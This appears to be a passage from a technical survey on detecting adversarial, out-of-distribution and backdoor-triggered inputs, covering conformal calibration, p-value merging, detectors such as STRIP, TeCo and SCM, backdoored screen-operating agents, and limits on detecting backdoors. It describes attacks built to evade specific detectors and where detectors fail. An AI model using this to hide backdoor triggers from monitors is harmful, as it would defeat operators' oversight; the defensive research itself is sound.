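Flagging a query whenever any one of several detectors does can push the false-positive rate above the bound set for each detector. Five detectors that each flag 5% of clean queries will together flag 22.6% of them if the detectors are independent (1 − 0.95⁵), and up to 25% if no clean query sets off more than one. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) calibrates three detectors at 5% each and accepts an input only if all three do, so its overall false-positive rate could be as high as 15%. The paper acknowledges that its guarantee covers each detector separately and not the three together.

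Adding the scores and setting one threshold for the sum avoids this problem, but the scores can then cancel out. In an example adapted from Magesh and colleagues, two scores are independent and normally distributed on clean queries. If an attack raises the first by three standard deviations and lowers the second by three, their sum has the same distribution as on clean queries, so a threshold with a 5% false positive rate catches only 5% of attacks. Testing each score separately at a 2.5% false positive rate catches 85%. If the attack instead raises both scores by one standard deviation, the sum catches 41% of attacks and the separate tests catch 31%. The best combination therefore depends on how the anomaly changes the scores, which the defender doesn't know.

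### Rules for merging p-values

Most methods first convert each score into a p-value, so that all scores are on a common scale. They then combine the query's K p-values into one.

The table shows the results of six combination rules for two invented queries to a five-layer network. Query A looks strongly anomalous at one layer, with p-values of 0.004, 0.35, 0.50, 0.62 and 0.81. Query B looks slightly anomalous at every layer, with p-values of 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.09 and 0.10. In the formulas, p₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest p-value.

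| Rule | Merged value | Valid when the p-values are | Query A | Query B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | K × smallest p-value | dependent in any way | 0.020 | 0.30 |
| Simes | smallest of K·p₍ᵢ₎/i | independent, or positively dependent in certain ways | 0.020 | 0.10 |
| Simes, corrected | Simes × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K) | dependent in any way | 0.046 | 0.23 |
| Fisher | chance that a chi-squared variable with 2K degrees of freedom exceeds −2 Σ ln pᵢ | independent | 0.10 | 0.005 |
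| Doubled mean | 2 × arithmetic mean | dependent in any way | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| Scaled harmonic mean | 3.6 × harmonic mean (for K = 5) | dependent in any way | 0.069 | 0.28 |

At a target false-positive rate of 5%, Bonferroni and both versions of Simes flag query A, and only Fisher flags query B. Fisher's rule adds up weak evidence, which is justified if each layer supplies new information. Layers rarely do, because each computes its features from the previous layer's. If all five layers always gave the same p-value, Fisher's rule would flag every query whose p-value was below 0.16, so the actual false-positive rate would be 16%.

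The last two rules belong to a family of averages that, when multiplied by a suitable constant, Vovk and Wang proved valid under any dependence between the p-values. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) uses this family to merge conformal p-values from several layers of a language model. The constants are chosen for the worst possible dependence, so these rules usually flag fewer clean queries than the operator allowed, but they also detect fewer attacks.

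### Recalibrating the merged value

An operator can use Fisher's rule, or any other, without assuming anything about dependence. The trick is to treat the merged value as one more score:

1. Fix the scores and the merging rule, and use a first set of clean images to turn each score into a p-value.
2. Put every image in a second clean set through the whole procedure and record its merged value.
3. Rank the query's merged value among those from the second set, and flag the query if its conformal p-value is at most α.

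By step 2 the procedure is a fixed function that turns an image into a single number, so the ranking argument gives the bound as it does for any other score. Dependence between layers changes the distribution of that number equally for calibration images and clean queries. The second set must share no images with the first, just as the SCM score needs separate images for its covariance and its threshold.

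Recalibration also uses the whole false-positive allowance. If the five scores are nearly identical, Bonferroni, which tests each at 1%, gives an overall false-positive rate of about 1% instead of 5%. In the earlier example of normal scores with an AUROC of 0.95, this lowers the detection rate from 75% to 50%. For a calibration-conditional guarantee with α = δ = 5%, recalibration needs at least 59 images in the second set. Bonferroni with the exact binomial rule needs 459, because each of the five thresholds must keep its false-positive rate at or below 1% with 99% confidence.

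### Nearest neighbours in every layer

Raghuram and colleagues designed their framework, JTLA, as a set of interchangeable parts. Their own version works as follows:

1. In each layer, find the query's k nearest neighbours among labelled clean images and count how many belong to each class.
2. Compare these counts with the proportions πᵢ that are typical for the predicted class, using the statistic Σ kᵢ ln(kᵢ / (kπᵢ)), where kᵢ is the count for class i. Do the same for each class the query might really belong to.
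3. Convert the statistics into p-values, for single layers and for pairs of layers.
4. Merge the p-values for each class with Fisher's rule or the harmonic mean.
5. Compute a final score from the merged values and compare it with a threshold.

Suppose a sticker makes the network read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, and k is 16. For images that the network labels "speed limit", neighbours in some early layer are typically 90% speed-limit signs, 5% stop signs and 5% warning signs. The altered sign has 13 stop signs and 3 speed-limit signs as neighbours, which gives a statistic of 31.5. An ordinary speed-limit sign with 14 speed-limit signs, 1 stop sign and 1 warning sign as neighbours has a statistic of about 0.05.

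The final score depends on the kind of anomaly. An adversarial image is made from an ordinary image of another class, so it should look unusual for its predicted class and normal for some other class. Its score is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of the largest merged p-value among the other classes to the merged p-value for the predicted class. An out-of-distribution image need not resemble any class, so its score is minus the logarithm of the merged p-value for the predicted class alone.

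Raghuram and colleagues choose a threshold at which the detector flags at most a share α of the clean images, and say that it then accepts clean inputs with a probability close to 1 − α. The guarantee is only approximate because the same images also supplied the neighbours, the class proportions and the p-values. Setting the threshold on clean images not used in those steps would fix this. Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection*, object that the output is not a valid p-value, because Fisher's rule ignores the dependence between layers. This does not affect the guarantee, because the detector sets its threshold from the final scores of clean images instead of comparing the merged value directly with α.

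In tests on three image data sets, JTLA beat five earlier detectors at finding adversarial images in almost every comparison. On out-of-distribution images, it beat the two detectors trained without anomalies, but not a Mahalanobis detector trained with them.

#### Testing distances instead of counts

*p-DkNN* (Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues, 2022) replaces the neighbour counts with distances. In each layer, it measures the query's distance to its nearest clean images and runs an analysis of variance, which tests whether the average distance differs between classes. If the averages differ, t-tests compare the classes in pairs. The method corrects the p-values for the number of tests, averages them across layers and doubles the result, then averages and doubles again across the rival classes. It returns a label if some class has a p-value below α, and otherwise abstains. A last check rejects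 queries that lie too far from the region occupied by the predicted class.

Here the null hypothesis is that the network should abstain, so α is meant to limit how often the method accepts a query it should have rejected, not how often it rejects a clean one. Dziedzic and colleagues report that a strict version can reject 10% of clean handwritten digits. Even the bound on accepted anomalies is doubtful, because a small p-value shows only that the query is nearer to one class than to the others. For example, a Swedish information sign could be far from every class but still clearly nearest to stop signs.

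Distances to neighbours can reveal anomalies that counts of the neighbours' classes miss. In an experiment with points in a plane, Dziedzic and colleagues tuned each detector to accept 96.5% of clean points, then tested it on a cluster well beyond one of the three classes. Raghuram and colleagues' method, which uses class counts, accepted 97.5% of these anomalies, while p-DkNN, which uses distances, accepted none. A point far out on one side has neighbours from a single class, so its counts look ordinary.

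Results on images were less impressive. On German traffic signs, p-DkNN rejected 11.2% of clean images and accepted 26.9% of CIFAR-10 photographs. A simple threshold on the network's confidence rejected 10.0% of clean images and accepted only 16.9% of the photographs. Against PGD, a standard adversarial attack, p-DkNN did better than the confidence threshold, but it still accepted 82.6% of the altered signs.

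### From channels to layers to one p-value

Haroush and colleagues build their test, MaSF (Max-Simes-Fisher), in stages. A convolutional layer has many channels, each responding to one kind of pattern across the image.

1. For each channel, take the largest activation anywhere in the image and compute a two-sided p-value, since unusually weak responses are suspicious too.
2. Merge the channels of each layer with Simes' rule, and rank the result among training images to get a p-value for the layer.
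3. Merge the layers with Fisher's rule.
4. Rank that result among held-out clean images of one class to get the final p-value.

Step 4 is the recalibration described above, so the test is valid even if Fisher's assumption of independence fails. The marginal false-positive rate is at most α if the detector requires a small p-value against every class, as in the earlier rule for true classes. If the detector uses only the predicted class, the bound rises to the network's error rate plus α times its accuracy. For a network that is right 95% of the time, a 5% target then gives a bound of 9.75%. Grouping the held-out images by predicted class instead of true class would bring the bound back to 5%.

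The printed algorithm also has a small error. It adds 1 to a count, then subtracts the resulting fraction from 1, so a query that outscores every held-out image gets a p-value of zero. With 100 images per class and a 5% target, this raises the average false-positive rate to 5.9%.

Haroush and colleagues tested MaSF on 18 combinations of network, training data and anomalies. At a 5% false-positive rate, it detected 96.4% of anomalies on average and 83.7% in the worst case. The same detector restricted to its best single layer averaged 64.7%. MaSF merges channels with Simes' rule and layers with Fisher's rule, and swapping the two rules lowered the average to 90.1%. They infer that anomalies disturb a few channels, or several closely correlated ones, but have some effect in many layers.

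To allow comparison with earlier work, these runs ranked each score against the scores of the network's own training images and set the threshold on clean test images. Ranking against training images voids the false-positive guarantee. Haroush and colleagues acknowledge this and report that results barely changed in a separate experiment with held-out data.

### Eleven scores and a conditional guarantee

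Magesh and colleagues wanted a guarantee for the particular calibration set in hand and a method that accepts any mixture of scores. Their test adapts the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which statisticians normally use to test many hypotheses at once. It sorts the K conformal p-values of one query and flags the query if, for any i:

p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ αi / (C·K), where C = (1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)

This test is the corrected Simes rule with an extra factor of 1 + ε to allow for a calibration set that is unrepresentative by chance. If the calibration set is large enough, then by the paper's Theorem 1 the false-positive rate is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ, however the scores depend on each other.

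With five scores, ε = 1 and α = δ = 5%, their condition requires about 5,900 calibration images, a hundred times the minimum for recalibrating a single merged score. A smaller set also makes the test insensitive. With 11 scores, ε = 1, a 5% target and 1,000 images, no score can cause a flag on its own, because the smallest possible p-value is 0.0010 and the rule requires 0.00075 or less.

Their experiments combined Mahalanobis and Gram scores from several layers with the energy score, giving 11 scores for ResNet34 and 9 for DenseNet. The table gives the range of detection rates over four sets of anomalies for networks trained on CIFAR-10, at a 10% false-positive rate.

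| Score | ResNet34 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 73.2–81.2% | 42.4–96.9% |
| Mahalanobis, penultimate layer | 82.8–91.0% | 82.8–93.0% |
| Gram, summed over layers | 92.3–96.0% | 80.0–90.0% |
| All scores combined | 97.0–98.0% | 94.6–97.8% |

Combining scores mainly improves the worst case, which matters most to a defender who can't predict the anomaly. More scores do not always help. For DenseNet and ImageNet photographs, adding the Gram scores to the other two kinds lowered the detection rate from 98.1% to 97.2%.

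Measured false-positive rates stayed below the bound in all four settings tested, but the theorem does not fully cover these experiments. With 11 scores, ε = 1, a 10% target and δ = 5%, the theorem requires about 12,000 calibration images, and the experiments used 5,000. Those images also came from the training data, which the pre-trained networks had probably already seen.

### How far to trust the comparisons

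Detection rates like these depend on which clean images set the threshold. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) showed this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, using more than 530,000 extra house-number images from SVHN. They formed 53 separate calibration sets of 10,000 images, used each to set a threshold with a target false-positive rate of 10%, and measured the actual rate on the remaining images. The 53 rates closely followed the Beta distribution that theory predicts, which here has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points.

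Conformal AUROC is a proposed benchmark metric that allows for chance variation in the sample of clean inputs. It replaces the measured false-positive rate at every threshold with an upper limit from Bates and colleagues' adjustment. On OpenOOD, a large public benchmark, the correction at δ = 1% usually lowered AUROC by 0.01 to 0.02, and leading methods often differ by less than that. The correction does not allow for chance in the sample of anomalies, or for the possibility that real anomalies differ from the benchmark's.

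The same benchmark casts doubt on some multi-layer scores. These are the results for a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, when the anomalies resemble the training data:

| Score | Ordinary AUROC | Conformal AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest neighbours, one layer | 0.907 | 0.897 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.867 | 0.855 |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 0.605 | 0.587 |
| Gram, several layers | 0.526 | 0.507 |

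Gram scores did well in older comparisons, where the anomalies came from visibly different datasets, but they perform close to chance here. Haroush and colleagues had expected early layers to contribute little when anomalies resemble the training data, and including many uninformative layers in a merged score adds noise.

### Score combining since 2025

In *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, Reehorst and Schniter (2025) use recalibration with a calibration-conditional guarantee. They merge up to 24 scores, use separate clean images to compute a conformal p-value for the merged score, and choose the cut-off from the Beta distribution. This choice of cut-off is equivalent to the exact binomial rule, so it needs far fewer images than Magesh and colleagues' theorem.

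The merging rule converts each p-value to a z-value, its equivalent on the standard normal scale, with the sign reversed so that high values are anomalous. A score with z-value u contributes u²/2 if u is above 0.25, and otherwise a small amount that changes only slowly with u. A strongly anomalous score therefore counts heavily, and a very typical one can do little to cancel it.

At a 5% false-positive rate, with CIFAR-10 as the clean data, this rule caught 86.2% of anomalies on average. Fisher's rule also caught 86.2%, Stouffer's, which adds the z-values, caught 86.3%, Simes caught 80.1%, and Bonferroni caught 79.2%. Once recalibration ensures validity, there is little reason to prefer a cautious rule when many scores each carry some evidence. Reehorst and Schniter set the thresholds for these figures on the test images, so the results can be used to compare the rules but not to test the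 guarantee.

Reehorst and Schniter also tried to model the dependence by including the covariance of the z-values in their rule, but average AUROC fell from 0.968 to 0.931. Going from a single heuristic score to all 24 raised the detection rate for LSUN scenes from 88.5% to 95.4%, but lowered it from 59.8% to 54.3% for CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like CIFAR-10's. They describe the choice of scores as an open problem.

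*COMBOOD* (Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues, 2026) adds a nearest-neighbour score from the penultimate layer to a Mahalanobis score based on the largest and smallest values entering each activation layer. With CIFAR-10 as the clean data, the sum has an AUROC of 0.911 for similar-looking anomalies, against the 0.907 that Novello and colleagues report for nearest neighbours alone. This difference is smaller than the conformal correction, but a comparison on the same test images could still show that it is real, and Rajasekaran and colleagues find most of their improvements statistically significant. They do not calibrate the sum, so they give no bound on false positives. Calibrating it on fresh clean images would provide one without changing how it ranks queries.

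## Heuristic detectors compared with calibrated ones

Most published detectors are heuristic, meaning that they may work well but have no proven bound on false positives, the clean queries they flag. Their designers noticed a pattern in attacks, for example that triggered images keep their predicted label when altered, and built a score on it. They then chose a threshold by convention or by tuning.

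### Tests that alter the query or the network

STRIP covers the query with other images and checks whether the classifier stays certain:

1. Blend the query with each of several clean images, for example ten of them at equal weight.
2. Classify each blend and compute the entropy of the class probabilities, −Σ pᵧ ln pᵧ, which is low when the classifier is certain.
3. Average the entropies and reverse the sign, so that certainty gives a high score.

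If someone blends an ordinary stop sign with a warning sign, the network might return probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for an entropy of 1.03. If the stop sign has a yellow square that survives the blending, the backdoored network might still give "speed limit" a probability of 0.98, for an entropy of about 0.11. The method fails when blending destroys the trigger, as it may when the trigger is a slight warping of the image. It may also fail against TaCT, whose trigger works only on images of chosen classes, because a blend is only partly an image of such a class.

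SCALE-UP makes four brighter copies of the query by multiplying every pixel value by 2, 3, 4 and 5, capping values at the maximum, and counts how many copies keep the original label. Ordinary images wash out and change label, but images with a strong trigger often keep theirs.

Both methods look for triggers that survive every kind of damage, but Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, found that real triggers survive some kinds much better than others. They applied 15 common image corruptions, at five levels of severity, to models with five different backdoors. As severity increased, accuracy on clean images fell at a similar rate under most corruptions. On triggered images, some corruptions quickly disabled the backdoor and others hardly affected it.

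Their detector, TeCo, measures this unevenness for a single query. For each corruption, it records the lowest severity that changes the predicted label, or 6 if none does. The score is the standard deviation of these numbers. With five corruptions, a clean sign might give 3, 4, 3, 4 and 4, for a score of 0.49. A triggered sign might give 1, 6, 6, 2 and 6, for a score of 2.23.

TeCo would miss a trigger that survived all the corruptions, since it would get a six for every corruption and therefore a score of zero, even though it would be the ideal target for STRIP. Liu and colleagues tried to construct attacks that avoid detection. They suspect that training a network for both clean accuracy and the backdoor causes the unevenness across corruptions, and that existing triggers can hardly avoid it.

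IBD-PSC alters the network rather than the query. The version that *IDEA* uses for screen-operating agents makes five altered copies of the network, multiplying the normalisation weights in the last k layers by 1.5 for k from 1 to 5. It then averages the probability of the original prediction over the five copies. The method relies on backdoor predictions staying confident under this amplification while ordinary ones lose confidence.

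Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorIDS*, hide the query piece by piece. Their detector is for pretrained vision encoders, networks that turn an image into features for other programs to use. It works as follows:

1. Divide the image into 256 patches and mask them one at a time in random order, stopping after three quarters of the sequence.
2. Run the encoder on each masked image.
3. Compute the average distance between the first five sets of features and multiply it by a constant s.
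4. Group the whole sequence with DBSCAN, a clustering method that joins points closer together than a given radius. The radius is the number from step 3.
5. Flag the image if the features form more than one cluster.

A working backdoor trigger dominates an image's features, so masking other parts of the image changes them very little. Once the mask covers enough of the trigger, the features jump to those of an ordinary image. A clean image's features change gradually under masking and stay in one cluster. Lowering the parameter s, which Huang and colleagues set by hand, catches more backdoors but also flags more clean images.

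### Tests that leave both unchanged

At each layer of the network, TED ranks clean images by their distance from the query and records the rank of the nearest one that has the query's predicted label. Suppose the network labels a stop sign with a trigger "speed limit". In early layers, the query is close to other stop signs, so the nearest speed-limit sign may rank 60th. In late layers, the nearest speed-limit sign ranks first. For an ordinary speed-limit sign, the recorded rank is usually at or near first in every layer. TED learns the usual sequences of ranks from clean images and flags queries with unusual ones.

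*Kill Two Birds with One Stone!* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea to detect both adversarial and triggered images. Both kinds must resemble one class in the early layers and another in the later ones, but the defender can't know at which layer the change occurs. The paper's detector, UniGuard, compresses each layer's features to a few numbers and treats the sequence as a signal over time. It amplifies small differences between signals with an LSTM (a network that processes sequences) and a conversion to frequencies. A final network, trained only on clean images, maps ordinary signals close to a single point, and UniGuard treats queries that land far from that point as suspicious.

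UniGuard doesn't use the predicted label, so it also works for networks that output a number instead of a class. Fu and colleagues report that UniGuard detected every type of attack they tried, while TED and a specialised detector of adversarial images each failed to detect some.

Many triggers leave traces in an image's high frequencies, which carry its fine detail. FREQ trains a separate network to recognise these traces, using clean images and artificially altered copies. Because FREQ doesn't use the classifier, it would treat the child's yellow note the same way whether or not the sign network has a backdoor. FREQ's developers also designed a smooth trigger that leaves few such traces.

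### The guarantee belongs to the threshold

These scores can have a guarantee too, since Theorem 1 of Xian and colleagues and the conformal p-value both apply regardless of how a score works. An operator who wants to bound STRIP's false positive rate can set aside ten clean images for blending, compute the STRIP scores of 1,000 other clean images, and set the threshold by the exact binomial rule.

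*IDEA* calibrated all the detectors it compared against, including STRIP, TeCo, SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC, which were published without a bound on false positives. It also lists the Mahalanobis distance as having no bound, although Xian and colleagues gave one for a version of that distance in 2023. "Heuristic" and "calibrated" therefore describe how someone set a detector's threshold. The SCM score is itself a heuristic for real networks, because the proof that a distance is optimal relies on assumptions that those networks do not meet.

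Some detectors need a small change before they can be calibrated. BackdoorIDS gives only a yes or no for a chosen s, but an operator can find, for each image, the smallest s at which the features form a single cluster. Any larger s also gives a single cluster, so the smallest s can serve as a score, with high scores being anomalous. Calibrating this score replaces the hand-set constant with one that has a known false-positive rate.

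SCALE-UP's score has only five values, so ties can stop a calibrated version from flagging anything, as happened in *IDEA*. Averaging the probability of the original label over the copies, instead of counting unchanged labels, would remove most ties but requires a classifier that returns probabilities.

Calibration cannot make a poor score detect attacks. In *IDEA*'s tests, IBD-PSC had an AUROC of 0.025 against one trigger, which means that triggered steps nearly always scored lower than clean ones. The detector caught nothing, even though its threshold was valid. Reversing the score would have given an AUROC of 0.975, but a defender who has never seen the attack has no way of knowing that.

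### STRIP, SCALE-UP and FREQ beside SCM

Xian and colleagues measured the AUROC of three heuristic detectors on German traffic signs. LIRA and M-attack, the last two attacks in the table, train the network to keep the features of triggered images close to those of clean ones.

| Attack | STRIP | SCALE-UP | FREQ | SCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| SSBA | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
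| Adaptive Patch | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Adaptive Blend | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| LIRA | – | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| M-attack | – | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

SCM does at least as well as the others in every row. On CIFAR-10, STRIP matches it with an AUROC of 1.0 against BadNets, whose crude patch is the type of trigger that best fits STRIP's assumption. STRIP reaches 0.84 against the Dynamic attack but only 0.39 to 0.76 against the other eight attacks, where SCM scores at least 0.92.

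Xian and colleagues describe their improvement over STRIP as up to 300%. The largest gap in their main table is an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.33, a ratio of 2.6. Ratios exaggerate differences in AUROC because random guessing already gives 0.5.

M-attack is a better test of SCM than the other attacks because Xian and colleagues designed it to keep triggered images close to clean ones in Mahalanobis distance, the quantity that SCM measures. Under M-attack, SCM's lead over FREQ shrinks to 0.02. This comparison is still not quite fair, because M-attack was not designed to evade FREQ. Comparing detectors against attackers who know the defence would require a separate attack designed for each detector.

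### Detection and false-positive rates on CIFAR-10

Lin and colleagues compared 12 heuristic detectors with their own, using the settings each method's designers recommended. The detectors screened training images, not live queries. The table gives the detection rate followed by the false-positive rate, both in percent, for four of the detectors. "Imbalanced" means the largest class had 100 times as many training images as each of the others.

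| Detector | BadNets, balanced | BadNets, imbalanced | Blended, balanced | Blended, imbalanced | WaNet, balanced | WaNet, imbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 98.5 / 10.3 | 49.5 / 22.4 | 84.4 / 15.6 | 37.6 / 29.1 | 13.3 / 29.9 | 7.9 / 16.2 |
| SCALE-UP | 100 / 19.3 | 90.7 / 45.3 | 77.1 / 20.1 | 52.0 / 41.8 | 84.2 / 19.9 | 50.1 / 24.6 |
| TED | 100 / 2.9 | 76.9 / 9.3 | 94.3 / 6.4 | 71.4 / 16.3 | 92.6 / 8.8 | 54.3 / 17.7 |
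| IBD-PSC | 99.4 / 4.5 | 85.4 / 12.0 | 97.9 / 5.1 | 74.7 / 17.5 | 95.6 / 7.3 | 63.4 / 20.3 |

Even on balanced data, SCALE-UP flagged about a fifth of the clean images in each of the three tests. STRIP flagged clean images more than twice as often as images with the WaNet trigger, which warps the picture slightly. This agrees with Xian and colleagues, who found an AUROC of 0.39 for STRIP on WaNet.

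Imbalance made every detector worse. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the network's bias towards the largest class, which makes clean images keep their label when SCALE-UP brightens them, as triggered images do. STRIP has a similar problem because some clean images from small classes already have low entropy. Their explanation for IBD-PSC is less convincing, because they describe it as a test of maximum margins, which does not match the method that *IDEA* describes.

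An operator could lower the false-positive rates by calibrating each detector on clean images with the same class mix. The table cannot show how many attacks the detectors would still catch after that calibration.

#### Why these numbers do not rank the detectors

Against BadNets on imbalanced data, SCALE-UP caught 90.7% of triggered images and flagged 45.3% of clean ones, while IBD-PSC caught 85.4% and flagged 12.0%. Adding random flags to IBD-PSC is enough to match SCALE-UP's higher detection rate at the same false-positive rate. If the defender runs IBD-PSC and then flags 38% of the remaining images at random, the false-positive rate rises to 45.3% and the detection rate to 90.9%, slightly above SCALE-UP's.

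On balanced data, TED caught as many BadNets images as SCALE-UP, with a false-positive rate of 2.9% instead of 19.3%. TED is therefore better for an operator who can accept a rate of 2.9%. The result doesn't show which detector is better for an operator who needs 0.5%, because raising both thresholds can change their ranking. Lin and colleagues' own detector doesn't provide a common rate either, since its false-positive rate also varied from attack to attack.

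The two comparisons also differ on STRIP. For the Blended attack on CIFAR-10, Xian and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.61. Lin and colleagues report that STRIP flags 84.4% of triggered images and 15.6% of clean ones, leaving 84.4% of clean images unflagged. Their AUROC must be at least 0.844 × 0.844, or 0.71, because a flagged triggered image always scores higher than an unflagged clean one. The networks and attack settings differed, and Lin and colleagues scored images that the network had seen in training. A detector may therefore rank differently in two papers, even for the same attack and data set.

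### What a fair comparison requires

Experimenters should compare detectors at the same false-positive rate. They choose a target rate in advance, calibrate every score to it by the same rule, and compare detection rates. They should also measure the false-positive rate on separate clean images, because tied scores or a small calibration set can leave one detector's rate well below the target and make that detector look worse than it is.

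*IDEA* comes closest to this standard, though it studies agents instead of image classifiers. The table shows the detection rates of four calibrated scores at a 1% target, with a column for each trigger on the agent's screen.

| Score | Icon in a corner | Banner | Icon at a random position | Faint overlay | Icon that makes the agent type text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCo | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
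| IBD-PSC | 0.0% | 2.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.9% | 99.9% | 53.2% | 89.1% | 100% |
| *IDEA*'s own score | 100% | 100% | 96.2% | 89.8% | 99.9% |

STRIP caught 93.7% of the steps with an icon in the corner, but at most 16.9% of those with any other trigger. That test counted triggered steps differently, so its results don't belong in the table. TeCo and IBD-PSC failed, but this is weak evidence about how well they work on image classifiers, because they weren't designed for agents that choose where to click.

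The detectors should also get the same total number of clean images. If each gets 1,000, TeCo can use them all to set the threshold because its score needs none, and the exact binomial rule at a 5% target gives an average false-positive rate of 3.9%. SCM might use 700 for its mean and covariance and 300 for the threshold, which lowers the average rate to 3.0% and reduces detection somewhat. A comparison favours SCM if it gives each detector 1,000 images for the threshold and does not count the additional images SCM uses for its mean and covariance.

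The amount of computation per query also matters, because many scores improve with more copies of the query. The table gives the number of extra network runs for each score. The figures for STRIP, SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC are for the versions described above.

| Detector | What the defender needs from the network | Clean images needed for the score | Extra runs per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREQ | nothing | yes | 0 |
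| SCALE-UP | label | no | 4 |
| TeCo | label | no | up to 75 |
| STRIP | class probabilities | yes | 10 |
| IBD-PSC | weights | no | 5 |
| BackdoorIDS | final features | no | about 190 |
| TED | features of many layers, label | yes | 0 |
| UniGuard | features of many layers | yes | 0 |
| SCM | late features | yes | 0 |

In *IDEA*'s timings, an agent took 0.65 seconds per step. A Mahalanobis distance that reused the agent's own computations added 0.034 seconds, while TeCo, with up to 25 corrupted screenshots, took 13 to 15 seconds. A delay on that scale would rule the detector out for a car approaching a stop sign, however well it ranked on detection.

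Finally, the test attacks should be new to the people who designed the score. The *IDEA* researchers chose the final form of their score after seeing results for all five triggers in the table above, then tested it unchanged on two new backdoored models. On one model it caught 97.5% of triggered steps, while the simpler Mahalanobis distance caught 99.8%. On the other it caught 88.3%, while an earlier, simpler version of the score caught 94.8%. The same problem affects any paper that compares a new detector with old ones on attacks its designers had available while they worked.

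### Where heuristics keep an advantage

Many operators rent a classifier through an online service that returns only a label. They cannot compute SCM, TED or UniGuard because they never see the features. SCALE-UP and TeCo still work but need extra queries. Liu and colleagues tested TeCo on five data sets and seven attacks. They report an AUROC about 10% higher than that of two earlier detectors that also need no access to the model's internals.

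TeCo, SCALE-UP and BackdoorIDS can also score a query without any clean images, which helps an operator who does not know what data the model's seller used. But the operator still has to choose a threshold, and without clean images nobody knows its false-positive rate. A possible compromise is to calibrate on recent traffic. A small share of attacks in that traffic, as in any calibration set, hardly affects the bound on false positives, but it will probably make the detector miss more attacks.

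Testing how a prediction responds to changes can also show whether an image has a robust trigger, which distance does not show. A snowy stop sign may lie far from the clean mean, but its label probably changes when someone blends it with other images, so STRIP is less likely than SCM to flag it. SCM is more likely than STRIP to flag a Swedish information sign or an adversarial sticker that stops working when the image gets brighter. STRIP and SCALE-UP are likely to miss both, since neither image has a robust trigger.

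*IDEA*'s score is a heuristic test with a calibrated threshold. It measures how far the agent's internal state moves when someone changes the instruction or blurs part of the screen. For the icon at a random position, the comparison included only steps that were already unusually far from the clean mean. Among these, *IDEA*'s score separated triggered steps from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.791 for the Mahalanobis distance.

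## What can be proved about missed attacks

A false positive involves only clean queries, so a defender can bound the false-positive rate with a sample of clean images. The miss rate depends on the attack, and the defender has no sample of that. Any detector that doesn't flag everything lets some images pass, and if all of an attacker's triggered images are among them, the detection rate is zero. So no detection rate above zero holds against all attacks, which is why Theorem 1 of Xian and colleagues covers only false positives. Any theorem that bounds the miss rate has to exclude some attacks, and it is useful only if real attacks are not among those excluded.

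### An impossibility theorem, premise by premise

An obvious restriction is to rule out attacks that resemble clean data. Pichler and colleagues prove that this is not enough. Their theorem is about deciding whether a model's training data contained a backdoor, and it has four premises:

1. The training set has N samples, each an image with its label. In a clean set, all of them are independent draws from a clean distribution P₀. In a backdoored set, some share of them comes from the attacker's distribution P_b instead.
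2. P₀ and P_b barely overlap. Their total-variation distance is at least 1 − ρ, where ρ is a small number above zero.
3. The detector does not know P_b. It may know the whole training set and the exact clean distribution.
4. The detector's error probability is at most e for every pair of distributions that satisfies premise 2, when clean and backdoored training sets are equally likely.

If the number of possible samples is infinite, e cannot be lower than 1/2, so some attack reduces the detector to tossing a coin. If there are V possible samples, the training set must satisfy:

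N ≥ √(L²/4 + (ρV − 1)L) − L/2, where L = ln(1/(2e))

A real defender has only the trained model and some clean images. That is less than premise 3 allows, so the theorem applies to real defenders too. The number of clean images does not appear in the formula, and collecting more does not help.

The birthday problem explains the square root. Suppose there are a million possible images, all equally common in clean data. The attacker picks 10,000 of them at random and draws the whole training set from that pool, so ρ is 1%. Each training image looks ordinary to a detector that does not know the pool, so the detector can only look for repeats, which tend to appear sooner in a small pool. Among 50 training images, the chance of a repeat is about 12% for the attacker's pool and 0.1% for clean data, so the detector can do little better than guess. By the formula, the detector needs at least 127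 training images to reduce the error to 10%.

For real images, V is the number of possible combinations of pixel values. With e = 10% and ρ = 0.1%, Pichler and colleagues calculate that CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training samples, would need at least 10^3697. For LISA, a collection of US traffic signs, the figure is 10^369904. Both figures are for detecting a backdoored model rather than a triggered query.

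Nearly all of this difficulty comes from not knowing the attack. If the attacker supplied all the training data and the detector knew both distributions, a single training sample would reduce the error to 0.05%. Pichler and colleagues also prove that detection is possible without knowing P_b when V is small. But even with only 100 possible samples, a tenth of the data backdoored and the same e and ρ, their sufficient condition requires about 3.8 million training samples.

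#### The corollary for single queries

A corollary extends the theorem to queries. Suppose that 1% of cases are triggered queries to a backdoored model and the other 99% are clean queries to an honest model. If the number of possible samples is infinite, every detector has an error of at least 1% against some attack, which is no better than never flagging anything.

With finitely many samples, the formula is the same except that 2e is replaced by e divided by the smaller of the two shares. Cutting the error from 1% to 0.2% on CIFAR-10 would again take at least 10^3697 training samples.

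### Are real attacks that varied?

The theorem depends mainly on premise 4, which requires success against every pair of nearly disjoint distributions. Some of these pairs do not resemble a backdoor. In the birthday example, the attacker's images could all be correctly labeled, and the network would then learn nothing harmful. The clean distribution can be equally unrealistic, since the theorem allows clean images to be pure noise.

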